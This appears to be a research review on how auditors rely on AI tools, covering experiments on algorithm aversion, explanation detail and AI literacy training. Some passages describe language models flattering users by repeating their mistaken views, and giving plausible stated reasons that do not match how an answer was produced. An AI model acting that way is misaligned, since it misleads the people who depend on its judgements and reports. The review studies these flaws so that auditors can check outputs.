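In the case, an oil and gas company had reduced the recorded value of a patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's software, E-Val, valued the patent lower, which implied a further reduction of $10.5 million. Participants read either that E-Val could adapt and find new predictors or that its method stayed constant. They also saw forecasts of natural gas prices, a major influence on the patent's value. In one version the forecasts were steady, and in the other they were volatile and disagreed with each other.

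When the forecasts were volatile, auditors proposed an average reduction of $6.6 million if the evidence came from the learning tool and $5.0 million if it came from the fixed tool. When the forecasts were steady, the averages were $5.7 million and $6.7 million, a difference that could be due to chance. The $1.6 million gap under volatile forecasts narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, even though Ulla and Commerford used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The overall pattern was significant on a one-sided test but would not have been on a two-sided one.

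They found a similar pattern among 145 online participants with business or economics degrees, who estimated the patent's value themselves and then saw an E-Val figure 20% lower. Under volatile forecasts, the average weight of advice was 0.75 for the learning tool and 0.63 for the fixed one. Under steady forecasts, the averages were 0.62 for the learning tool and 0.64 for the fixed one. Volatility also raised participants' trust in the learning tool, and those who trusted it more gave its advice more weight.

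Ulla and Commerford found it encouraging that people relied more on learning tools in uncertain conditions. But they did not vary how accurate the tools were, so their results can't show whether the extra reliance was appropriate. A tool that learns from past gas prices may be no better than a fixed one when the market changes in a new way.

Teaching auditors how the tool reaches its decisions suits this problem well, because their own decisions depended partly on a belief about how it worked. A useful lesson would explain which data the tool was trained on, when it was last retrained and who checked the results afterwards. Some auditors might then, perhaps rightly, rely on it less. Figures on the tool's past accuracy in volatile markets would be a more direct test of the belief, but providing them is a separate intervention.

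The firm should also review how it describes the tool. In *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises* (2025), an article from Gies Business, the business school where Ulla teaches, she says that a firm's description of a system's capabilities can significantly influence how people rely on it. If the firm announces a tool as "adaptive" without saying what it adapts to, a course may have to correct an impression that the firm created.

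### Hidden calculations

Some auditors may be reluctant to rely on a tool because they cannot see how it reached its figure. In *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, Holmstrom (2021) tested this along with the effect of psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work is one's own. The participants were 161 auditors from two Big Four firms, most in their first year as seniors.

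The auditors examined a company's provision for future warranty claims. An independent estimate of the cost was well above management's figure. For one group, the estimate came from a predictive model in a data analytics tool, and the printout showed only the inputs and the result. The other group saw an Excel calculation that linked the inputs to the result. Holmstrom also let some auditors choose which product characteristics the estimate should take into account, while others learned that their team had already chosen. All the auditors then rated how likely it was that management's figure contained a material misstatement. A higher rating meant more reliance on the independent estimate.

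Across all participants, neither change had a clear effect, and the four groups' average ratings lay between 5.3 and 5.7 on an 11-point scale. Holmstrom then separated the auditors by how familiar they were with warranty provisions. Among the 61 who knew more about them, the average was 4.1 when the calculation was hidden and the team had chosen the inputs, but between 5.4 and 5.7 in the other three groups. Less familiar auditors gave their highest average rating, 6.5, when the calculation was hidden and the team had no choice of inputs. Holmstrom suggests that they may have relied on the estimate "blindly" because they knew too little to question it.

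This explanation is plausible but needs a new test. Holmstrom focused on the more familiar auditors after finding no effect in the full sample, and the group that averaged 4.1 had only 12 members. The independent estimate was never deliberately wrong, so the high rating among less familiar auditors does not prove over-reliance.

If the pattern is real, the two groups need different lessons. Auditors who know the subject and distrust a hidden calculation may benefit from learning how the tool reaches its decisions. Holmstrom's result does not show that such training works, because Holmstrom tested an explanation rather than training. Auditors who know little about warranties should probably learn first why some products fail more often or cost more to repair. Without that knowledge, they can learn which inputs the model uses and still not notice that an important one is missing.

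Letting auditors choose an input might also help, but it could make them slower to reject the tool's mistakes. Holmstrom cites research showing that people judge things more favourably when they feel they own them.

### Threatened expertise

Experienced auditors may resist AI because it seems to make their own skills less valuable. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Most participants ranked analytical thinking and problem solving among their strongest skills, and advanced data analytics and IT among their weakest.

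In the first experiment, each auditor wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skills, then worked on a case that appeared to be unrelated. In the case, a valuation specialist pointed out that management had chosen an aggressive discount rate, the rate used to convert expected future cash into a value today. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version, but in some the specialist had relied more heavily on AI.

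Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI. They also considered the specialist less competent and the advice poorer. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice for relying on AI.

That result alone does not show that auditors normally feel threatened, because writing about a weakness could have created the feeling. The second experiment is more informative because it added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work (Moone, 2026, *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*). Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than the neutral group did. Peecher and colleagues' article reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so a firm cannot use it to estimate how much the exercise would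 achieve.

The specialist's advice was always sound, so the researchers counted greater reliance as an improvement. The writing exercise may have made auditors better at telling sound advice from unsound advice, or only more willing to accept advice that relied on AI.

Teaching auditors how AI reaches its decisions would not remove a threat to their professional self-image, and could worsen it if the course opened by listing what experienced auditors don't know. Peecher and colleagues recommend pairing AI training with recognition of traditional audit skills. They also suggest calling the training "skill building", because "upskilling" can imply that people's current skills are inadequate. A course could recognize traditional skills by asking experienced auditors to use their accounting knowledge to find faults in a tool's output. Firms can add the writing exercise cheaply, and could assign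 it at random to half the classes to see whether it changes anything.

A survey of attitudes is not enough to diagnose this problem. Peecher and colleagues cite a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors thought that AI tools risked undermining professional judgement. Some of them may feel threatened, while others may have seen a tool make serious mistakes.

### Noticing a warning without following it up

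Auditors can understand a warning and still do nothing about it. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) studied 173 auditors in the Netherlands with an average of 4.5 years' experience. The tool was a set of five charts, not an AI system. Four fit the company's growing sales, but the fifth showed sharp falls in non-financial measures such as the number of employees and the size of its premises. Rising sales in a shrinking business can be a sign of fraud.

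One group helped develop the charts. They planned which data to use, read about the hours they had supposedly spent on the work and made one chart themselves. A second group inherited the charts from a colleague called Sam. A third inherited them with a memo from Sam describing how long it had taken to choose, collect and check the data. All three groups then worked with the same charts and data, under the same tight budget and approaching deadline.

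| Group | Called for more testing | Raised the warning with management or their own manager |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to develop the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

Auditors who inherited the charts were about half as likely to call for more testing as those who had helped develop them. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the inconsistency or in how reliable they thought the charts were. Those who had helped develop the charts felt more ownership of them, and Li and colleagues found evidence that this feeling explained part of the difference in testing.

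The memo costs little, but the evidence that it works is mixed. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025), a press release from one researcher's university, presents the increase in testing from 26% to 34% as a substantial improvement, but in the working paper that difference was not statistically significant. The memo clearly increased the share of auditors who raised the warning with someone, from 21% to 47%. Only the half of participants who generally feel more empathy for others showed this benefit.

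A fourth group had no charts and worked from the underlying data. Of these auditors, 53% raised the warning, compared with 21% of those who had inherited the charts. But they spent about 42% longer on the data than the auditors who had helped to develop the charts.

Teaching auditors more about how the charts worked would probably not have helped much, because those who failed to act had often seen the problem. The memo described Sam's effort and checks but did not explain the reasoning behind the charts. A better remedy would be to involve auditors in setting up the tool, or to make a named person responsible for resolving each warning. Time to investigate may matter too, but Li and colleagues kept time pressure constant, so they could not measure its effect. They expect the ownership problem to extend to AI tools, which auditors will often get from a central team, but they have not tested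 this.

False alarms are another reason why auditors may stop following up warnings. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that auditors responded to warnings from data analytics tools with less professional scepticism when the rate of false alarms was higher. This is partly reasonable, because a warning is weaker evidence of a problem when most warnings are false. If a tool wastes auditors' time with false alarms, the firm should first try to make it more selective, because a course that simply urges auditors to take every warning seriously would not reduce the number of false alarms.

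### Supervisors' preferences and impressive tools

Auditors also consider what their supervisors want. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment with 84 external auditors recruited through one researcher's professional contacts. The participants assessed a client's valuation of a business unit. The valuation supported the client's view that its goodwill, the extra amount it had paid to acquire a business, had not lost value. The researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies in the client's analysis that made the valuation too high.

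Some participants learned that the partner leading the audit thought earlier audits had been too sceptical, while others learned that the partner thought those audits had not been sceptical enough. The researchers also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than other tools on the market.

When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors with the supposedly sophisticated tool gave more weight to evidence that supported the client, but auditors with the supposedly less sophisticated tool did not. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the tool's reputation made no difference. The researchers concluded that the supposedly sophisticated tool made auditors expect a better evaluation from the partner if they reached the client's preferred conclusion.

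The researchers recommend training auditors to recognise which features of a tool matter to their judgement. This training should cover how the tool reaches its decisions, because an auditor who knows what it examined can see that even a sophisticated tool does not correct errors in the client's assumptions. But knowledge of the tool will not protect a junior auditor whose partner discourages awkward findings. The partner has to stop discouraging them, and the firm could have someone outside the team review decisions to dismiss a warning. The researchers did not test any of these remedies.

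### When the AI itself is wrong

None of these experiments gave auditors a wrong AI output and measured how often they accepted it. The goodwill study comes closest, but there the errors were in the client's analysis. The studies are therefore more informative about why auditors disregard good evidence than about over-reliance on AI.

Interviews and other qualitative research cannot fill this gap. Seethamraju and Hecimovic studied how audit firms deal with automation bias, complacency and loss of skills. They concluded that firms were prepared to manage these risks, for example by controlling where staff used AI tools and training auditors early in their careers. These precautions may work, but a firm's description of them does not show what its auditors accept from these tools.

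Generative AI may also lead auditors to rely on it too little or too much by making them less motivated. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments in which auditors either complete a task on loan losses themselves or instruct generative AI to do it. They predict that using AI will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgement on a later task. They also plan to test whether reminding auditors of what they find rewarding in their work reduces the harm. Because the AI completes the first task adequately, the results will not show whether auditors accept its mistakes.

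A firm can test this by reversing one of the existing cases. In the bank case, management could use all three price indices while the AI system leaves one out, so that the AI's proposed correction is wrong. Suppose a writing exercise about strengths raises the share of the AI's correction that auditors adopt from 40% to 70% in the original case. If the share rises just as much in the reversed case, the exercise has made auditors more willing to accept AI evidence but no better at judging it. If the share stays at 40% in the reversed case, they have become more selective.

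## Teaching how AI systems work in general

A general lesson on AI covers what many systems have in common, so a firm can give the same lesson to everyone and keep using it after changing suppliers. It may also help the firm meet the AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act. But the evidence that such lessons improve reliance is weak, and in one experiment a short lesson mainly made students reject more of the AI's correct answers.

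### What a general lesson contains

Most AI tools learn from data. Developers give a model many past examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit those examples well. A reserve model trained on ten years of claims reflects the patterns of those years, so a change in the law can make its figures wrong.

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the model to improve its predictions. When someone later asks a question, the model calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) wrote a lesson that explains this to school students with a fill-in-the-blank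 sentence. After "The dog is", most people would expect "furry" or "loyal", not "bottle".

The same process can produce fluent text that is false. Suppose an auditor asks a language model how long a lease runs. If the auditor has supplied the whole lease, which states a term of seven years, the model gives "seven" a high probability. If the auditor has supplied only the cover page, the model may still produce a number, because leases usually state one, and "five" or "ten" may be most likely. The two answers would sound equally confident. The lesson should add that many current tools also search documents and run calculations. Otherwise auditors may greatly underestimate what a system that "only predicts words" can do.

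A model may also repeat the user's own errors. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, suggest that this happens partly because words already in the conversation become more probable in the answer. An auditor who writes "I think the allowance is adequate, do you agree?" therefore makes agreement more likely. Puppart and Aru similarly warn in their lesson that asking whether a text is well written invites a yes, so it is better to ask for an evaluation and suggestions.

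The last part of the lesson covers how to question an AI's answer. Puppart and Aru advise students to ask the same question several times in different words, to ask for the reasoning step by step, and to verify facts in other sources. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but answers that agree can all be wrong. Written reasoning gives the auditor something to check, although an argument that looks sound can still start from an invented fact. Only verifying facts in other sources brings in evidence from outside the model, so auditors should rely on it most.

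Firms should use examples of mistakes that current models still make. Puppart and Aru illustrated ChatGPT's limits with mistakes from 2024, such as putting a short list of numbers in the wrong order. The leading models now rarely make such mistakes, so auditors who learned to look for them would be looking for the wrong faults.

### From general knowledge to one particular output

*AI Literacy for the Appropriate Use of LLMs*, a description of an Ulm University research project, states the usual hope that people who understand how these systems work and their limits will question what they produce. But auditors cannot identify false outputs just from knowing that language models invent facts. That knowledge may only make them less willing to accept outputs in general, without making them better at distinguishing correct outputs from false ones.

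A lesson helps auditors tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it teaches them a sign that is more common in wrong outputs, or a check that wrong outputs are more likely to fail. The auditor must then notice the sign, or have the documents and expertise to do the check and take the time to do it.

The registered protocol for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, an experiment on programming, describes an assistant that could not see the user's data file, so it guessed the column names and sometimes invented them. A person who knows that a model fills gaps with likely text can ask whether the assistant had the information it needed, and compare the names with the file. That check would catch the faulty code without making the person doubt code that was correct.

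An audit lesson could connect each general fact to a sign and a check in the same way:

| General fact | Sign that an output needs attention | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns the patterns in its training data | The case is unlike past cases, such as a claim under a new law | Compare the output with recent cases whose outcome is known |
| A language model can produce likely text when information is missing | A precise date, figure or reference that the auditor did not supply | Find it in the original document |
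| Words in the question influence the answer | The answer repeats the auditor's or management's view | Ask again in neutral words in a new conversation |

Omissions leave no such sign, so the auditor still has to read the original document to find them.

### A four-minute lesson for school students

Puppart and Aru tested their lesson in October 2024 on 36 Estonian school students aged 18 or 19. They randomly assigned 19 students to read the full text and 17 to read only its opening, which introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. Students took an average of 4.3 minutes to read the full text and 0.9 minutes to read the opening.

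The students then worked on eight mathematical puzzles with no time limit. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer and working from GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used. Four of the answers were wrong. Students decided whether to use each answer, and those who declined chose from four other options.

Students who had read the full lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. These averages give a d′, a measure of how well students distinguished right answers from wrong ones, of about 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it. The lesson seems to have made students more reluctant to accept any answer, and it may even have made them worse at judging which answers were right.

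This would be a poor trade-off for a tool with the accuracy typical of those used at work. If a tool were right 90% of the time and auditors behaved like these students, the lesson would lead them to reject about 160 more correct outputs per 1,000, but only about seven more incorrect ones.

With 36 participants, the experiment was far too small to reliably detect an effect on over-reliance of the size observed (d = 0.25). The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The estimated increase in under-reliance is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the full lesson, so the remaining readers may have been more careful than the control group.

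It remains plausible that the lesson created a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because an aversion should have reduced over-reliance as well. But over-reliance did fall by seven points, and the trial was too small to show whether that fall was real.

Few students seem to have checked GPT-4o's working. In one wrong answer, it calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its conclusion. The lesson did not make students take longer to decide. Across both groups, those who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, so extra time did not clearly help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

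The students also had little help in finding the right answer when they doubted the one they were shown. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right option only 22 times. The lesson taught them no mathematics, and because they worked from screenshots, they could not use much of its advice, such as rewording the question or asking it again. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether general knowledge helps people judge a finished answer, but it cannot show whether the lesson would make them better at using ChatGPT in a real conversation.

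### Teaching people to ask better questions

A longer lesson with practice had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. In a two-hour workshop, pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt (the instruction or question given to the model) would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

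Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o mini. The practice tasks had come from other subjects. Each problem included a suggested prompt, and half of them lacked information the model needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
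| Average score for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The increase in follow-up questions is the most useful finding because it shows pupils acting on weak answers. Workshop pupils' judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on the quality of the prompt. Control-group pupils got worse results when they replaced a good prompt with their own wording, but workshop pupils did not. The workshop may therefore have taught them what a prompt has to contain, as well as making them more critical.

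The evidence that they became better at telling good prompts from poor ones is weaker. Their average d′, a measure of this ability, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 in the control group, and the difference could be due to chance. The percentages of prompts accepted are not rates of over-reliance, because accepting a prompt comes before accepting an output.

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes to the workshop or the control group by timetable rather than at random, so earlier differences between the classes may explain some of the results. The control group had no alternative lesson, and the main analysis left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

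Koyuturk and colleagues tested a more specific lesson, on sycophancy. Their 60 online participants had an average age of 50 and little experience with chatbots. In each task, participants ranked items by their usefulness in an imagined emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and gave a final ranking. They did two tasks before the lesson and two after.

All participants watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy. A randomly chosen group then learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence, while the control group received general advice on writing clear prompts.

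Participants who started with poorer rankings received poorer advice. The more of their mistakes GPT-4o repeated, the less accurate their final rankings were. After the lesson on sycophancy, GPT-4o was less likely to put a wrong item in the same position as the participant had, but it was not clearly less likely to include the wrong items. The participants' final rankings were no more accurate than the control group's.

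Even the improvement in position is uncertain. On a related measure, GPT-4o's rankings had matched the trained group's more closely before the lesson, so part of the later fall in agreement may have been a return to normal. The experiment also cannot show the effect of general teaching about AI, because everyone watched the first video.

The main finding for auditors is that a user can introduce a mistake through the prompt, before there is any output to judge. If an auditor asks a language model to comment on a mistaken draft conclusion, the model may return a better-written version of the same mistake. Training can teach auditors to ask for an independent analysis before sharing their own view. Firms can also build neutral prompts into their tools, which would protect auditors who forget to do this.

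### AI literacy, warnings and general caution

People who already know more about AI seem to accept less of its advice. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues, 2025) reports an online programming experiment in which AI-literate participants took less advice from generative AI. The difference was greatest when the advice was bad, but they also took less of the good advice. The protocol planned for at least 550 US participants with programming skills, who would write code, see a version from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, and then revise their own.

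The researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire and did not teach it, so other differences between people may explain the result. Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, also reports that the relationship between AI literacy and algorithm aversion may not be linear. A firm cannot assume that each extra hour of teaching would have the same effect.

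Teaching can also make people rely on AI more. The protocol describes a 2023 experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read about AI let it make 14 percentage points more of their decisions. That was probably sensible, because the AI improved their performance on average, but the experiment reveals little about how they would have treated bad advice.

Two earlier experiments give more support to short lessons. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin found in 2021 that over-reliance fell after people read a short text warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among university students. Puppart and Aru point out that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

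Simply telling people to be sceptical seems to achieve little. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested such an instruction on 131 people in Germany and online, 61 of them students. Participants sorted geometric shapes into types or judged whether images were real, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in stages to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

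One group learned that the AI performed well but could make errors, and that they should use its advice. The other group received similar information, plus a reminder to stay cautious, trust their intuition about possible errors and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The groups barely differed in how much right or wrong advice they accepted. In a more detailed analysis, the cautious group benefited slightly less from right advice and was not clearly better protected from wrong advice. Since both groups knew that the AI could make errors, the experiment tested the effect of the added reminder, not the effect of mentioning errors.

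Participants noticed when the advice became worse. Their trust fell and did not recover when the advice improved, but their performance returned to its earlier level.

A shorter message worked better in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In the paper's second experiment, 198 online participants classified images of tissue from imaginary patients, with advice from a simulated AI. Half read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning roughly halved the share of wrong advice that participants followed, and they still accepted nearly all the right advice.

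| Experiment | Instruction | Wrong outputs accepted, with and without the instruction | Right outputs rejected, with and without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute lesson on ChatGPT | 48.7% and 55.9% | 36.8% and 19.1% |
| Peters and Scharlau | Call for caution | 44.2% and 46.0% | 14.9% and 14.1% |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | Warning about errors and bias | About 17% and 30% | Under 2% in both groups |

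In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute repeated the test with new participants. While the AI was giving advice, participants followed 32% of its wrong advice with the warning and 35% without it, a much smaller difference than before. Participants without AI support made fewer mistakes on the same images than those with it. A warning may help, but a firm should not expect the large effect found in the second experiment.

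### What might separate lessons that helped from those that didn't

Length alone does not explain why the results differ. A warning of a few lines reduced over-reliance in one experiment, and a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance in another, but Puppart and Aru's four-minute lesson increased under-reliance.

Whether people could check the answer themselves probably matters more, because a warning can prompt them to check but cannot give them the ability to do it. Vicente and Matute's participants decided which of two colours covered more of an image, and they had already passed a practice test. The AI also made its mistakes on one type of image, so wary participants could notice a pattern. Puppart and Aru's students were given puzzles that many could not solve alone, and GPT-4o's mistakes differed each time.

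The type of AI may matter too. Both simulated systems displayed only a label, whereas GPT-4o gave several lines of plausible reasoning. Longer answers give people more to check but also more that can persuade them. However, telling people to distrust the AI failed even when it showed only a label, so persuasive text cannot be the only obstacle.

Practice is the most promising difference, but its effect is the hardest to isolate. Pupils in the French workshop practised judging and revising, and could use both skills in the test. They also had two hours of teaching, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so any of these could explain why they did better than the control group.

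Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau mention a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer reduced over-reliance on a language model, and suggest it may have worked because it stayed on screen throughout. However, a permanent disclaimer is part of the tool's design rather than training.

None of these experiments varied the possible causes one at a time. An audit firm could do so at modest cost. It could teach half its auditors a general lesson on how AI works and the other half an unrelated one, then ask everyone to judge the same AI summaries, with the source contracts available for only some of them. If the lesson helped auditors tell accurate summaries from inaccurate ones only when they had the contracts, the firm would know that the benefit depends on being able to check.

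### From students to auditors

Auditors should be better able than school students to use a general lesson, because they know what a plausible lease term or warranty provision looks like and can usually compare an output with the client's records. This advantage shrinks when they work outside their own field. An auditor who knows little about insurance may be no better at judging a reserve model's projection than the students were at judging GPT-4o's puzzles.

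Under-reliance is a particular concern because Big Four auditors in Commerford, Dennis and colleagues' experiment gave less weight to sound evidence when it came from AI. A lesson mainly about AI's failures could make this worse. Puppart and Aru recommend that future lessons also describe AI's strengths and the tasks on which it is reliable. A firm could also teach auditors about algorithm aversion itself, as one of the three modules in *The Impact of Algorithm Awareness Training on Competent Interaction* (2025) did for users of voice assistants.

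Auditors may also learn less from a general lesson because they already know its main points. The Estonian students reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, perhaps because they had already heard about the limitations. Many auditors in 2026 have used language models for years. A short test before the lesson would show which parts they need.

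Some of the content of general AI training will not apply to the tools auditors use. Advice on writing prompts helps an auditor who researches accounting questions with a chatbot, but a tool that sorts contracts may use prompts that only the firm's central team can change. Auditors who use that tool need to know how to judge its output and what to do when they doubt it.

Auditors also work under different conditions from the Estonian students, who had no deadline and could win a €20 gift card in a lottery. Auditors have tight budgets and answer for their conclusions. Accountability may make them check more, but time pressure may have the opposite effect. The students also took the test straight after reading, so they had no time to forget the lesson.

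Documentation requirements could help auditors make a habit of applying their general knowledge of AI. Auditors have to show how they evaluated an AI procedure's results, whereas none of these experiments required participants to record how they had checked each output so that someone else could review it. A firm can design its working papers to reinforce the training by requiring auditors to record which document and page they compared with the output. This record is harder to complete without doing the check than a tick box confirming that the auditor reviewed the output.

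## Teaching how a particular tool reaches its conclusions

A lesson on one tool can cover what a general lesson on AI leaves out, such as which data the tool doesn't receive and which assumption affects its answer most. Auditors can use these facts to check a particular output. But the experimental evidence for such lessons is weak. People who learn more about how an AI system works often rely on it more, but they don't usually become better at spotting its mistakes. The most relevant experiment with auditors couldn't test whether they spotted mistakes, because it didn't include any.

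### What the lesson should cover

Auditors need to know what the tool predicts, which inputs it uses and which it ignores, how it gets from inputs to output, which assumptions affect the result, and what would change its output. The table applies these points to a reserve model for car insurance and to the FRC's hypothetical contract tool, with some invented details.

| Topic | Reserve model | Contract tool |
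|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | The final cost of claims | Which contracts contain warning signs |
| Inputs it uses | Past claim payments and a forecast of how much people will drive | The contracts in the company's filing system |
| Inputs it ignores | Individual claim files and recent rises in repair costs | Side letters, emails and spoken promises |
| Method | Projects payments forward at the pace of earlier years | A language model extracts clauses, and a separate component turns the signs into a score |
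| Assumptions that move the result | Claims will settle as fast as before | The chosen signs are the ones that matter |
| What would change its answer | A higher driving forecast, or faster payment of claims | A refund term or a longer contract |

The information a tool ignores probably deserves the most training time, because nothing on the screen reveals it. A customer's right to a refund may appear only in a side letter, a separate agreement that a salesperson signed and never filed with the contract. If the tool reads only filed contracts, its score can't reflect that letter. An auditor who knows this will ask sales staff and customers about side letters even when every contract has a low score.

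To teach the method, the lesson should work through one calculation. Many reserve models use a technique called the chain ladder. Suppose total payments for a year's accidents have usually grown by half during the second year, and then by a fifth before the last claim closes. If the insurer has paid $10 million by the end of the first year, the model projects a final cost of $10 million × 1.5 × 1.2 = $18 million.

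Now suppose the courts were closed for part of the year, so the insurer has paid only $8 million for the same accidents. The model projects $14.4 million, although the accidents will cost as much as before. An auditor who has worked through this example knows to ask whether claims are settling more slowly than usual. Knowing only that the tool "uses machine learning on historical data" would not prompt that question.

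### The whole model and a single output

A global explanation describes how the tool behaves in general, for example how much the reserve rises when people drive more. A local explanation gives reasons for a single result, for example that this year's reserve is low mainly because people drove less. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) use these terms in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* and advise researchers to consider the difference when they evaluate AI systems.

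Training should focus on how the model works as a whole, because auditors can learn this in advance and use it to predict where the tool will fail. A local explanation, which covers a single output, is available only after the tool has produced that output.

Most local explanations are approximations. SHAP, a common technique, varies the inputs to one case, records how the output changes, and credits each input with a share of the result. If SHAP ranks mileage first for a used car's estimated price, mileage had a large influence on that estimate, but perhaps more than it should have. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues explain in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026) that such explanations may also be incomplete or misleading because they only approximate a complex model. Simple models avoid this problem because people can inspect all their workings. But Casolin, Salim and Newell note in *Evaluating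 the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) that a complete account may contain more than people can absorb.

Language models give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are easy to mistake for a record of what happened inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether it seems coherent to a person) from its faithfulness (whether it matches the process that produced the answer); an explanation can be highly plausible and still unfaithful.

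This can happen because the model writes its reasons as it writes any other text, one likely token at a time. If an auditor asks why the model classified a contract as a lease, the model writes the kind of reason that usually follows such a question, and that reason may not match the calculations behind the classification. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer, since the model continues from its own text, but it may still omit something that influenced the result.

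An auditor can partly test a stated reason by changing the input. Suppose the tool classifies a contract as a lease, and its stated reason is that the customer controls a warehouse. The auditor deletes the clause about control and runs the tool several times, since its answers may vary. If it still classifies the contract as a lease, that clause was not necessary for the answer. The clause may still have had some influence, because another clause could be enough to produce the same result.

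Even an unfaithful reason can be useful, because the auditor can check it against the contract. If the customer does control the warehouse, that fact supports the conclusion, whether or not the model used it. The auditor should treat the stated reason as a claim to verify and shouldn't record it in the working papers as a description of how the tool works.

### Audit managers and a $28 million disagreement

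Commerford and Holman tested whether auditors rely more on an AI system when it gives a fuller explanation. Their 98 participants were audit managers who averaged seven years in public accounting, and only 18 had used an AI system.

In the case, an insurer had set its claims reserve at $560 million. The audit firm's estimate was $588 million, which suggested the reserve was $28 million too low, a material amount. The gap came mainly from different forecasts of mobility, a measure of how much people travel. Management expected mobility to stay 16% below normal because of habits formed during the pandemic. The audit firm's specialist expected it to be only 10% below normal, which would mean more accidents and claims.

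Commerford and Holman randomly varied whether the firm's estimate came from human valuation specialists or from an AI system, and whether the accompanying memo was brief or detailed. Both memos gave the same forecast and named the same method, the chain ladder. The detailed memo added five reasons for expecting travel to recover, such as the easing of restrictions and the growing number of air passengers. The managers then proposed a correction to the reserve. These were the averages:

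| Source of the firm's estimate | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | $12.76 million | $16.66 million |
| Human specialists | $19.20 million | $15.74 million |

With the brief memo, managers proposed $6.4 million less when the estimate came from AI, a statistically significant difference that suggests algorithm aversion. With the detailed memo, the difference was less than $1 million. Commerford and Holman conclude that managers judged the estimate by its source when they had little information and by the evidence when they had more.

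The evidence that detail increased reliance on AI is weak. Corrections in the AI groups were $3.9 million higher with the detailed memo, but the one-tailed p-value was 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise at least this large about one time in ten if the detail had no effect. A two-tailed test would give about 0.20. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about $2 million to a rise of about $10 million. If the true rise is $3.9 million, a study would need roughly 117 managers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the two AI groups had 23 and 28.

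The apparent fall of $3.5 million in the human groups could also be due to chance. So could the similarity between the two groups with detailed memos, because the data can't rule out a difference of $5 million in either direction. Almost a fifth of the managers later misremembered whether a person or a system had produced the estimate. Commerford and Holman kept them in the analysis, which may have made the effect of the source look smaller than it was.

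The detailed memo may have been more persuasive. Managers who received it from the AI system agreed more with the system's assumptions, and those who agreed more proposed larger corrections. They might have examined the five reasons and found them convincing, or been impressed by the number of reasons. Across both sources, managers with the detailed memo rated their understanding of the specialist's process only slightly higher, and that difference could be due to chance.

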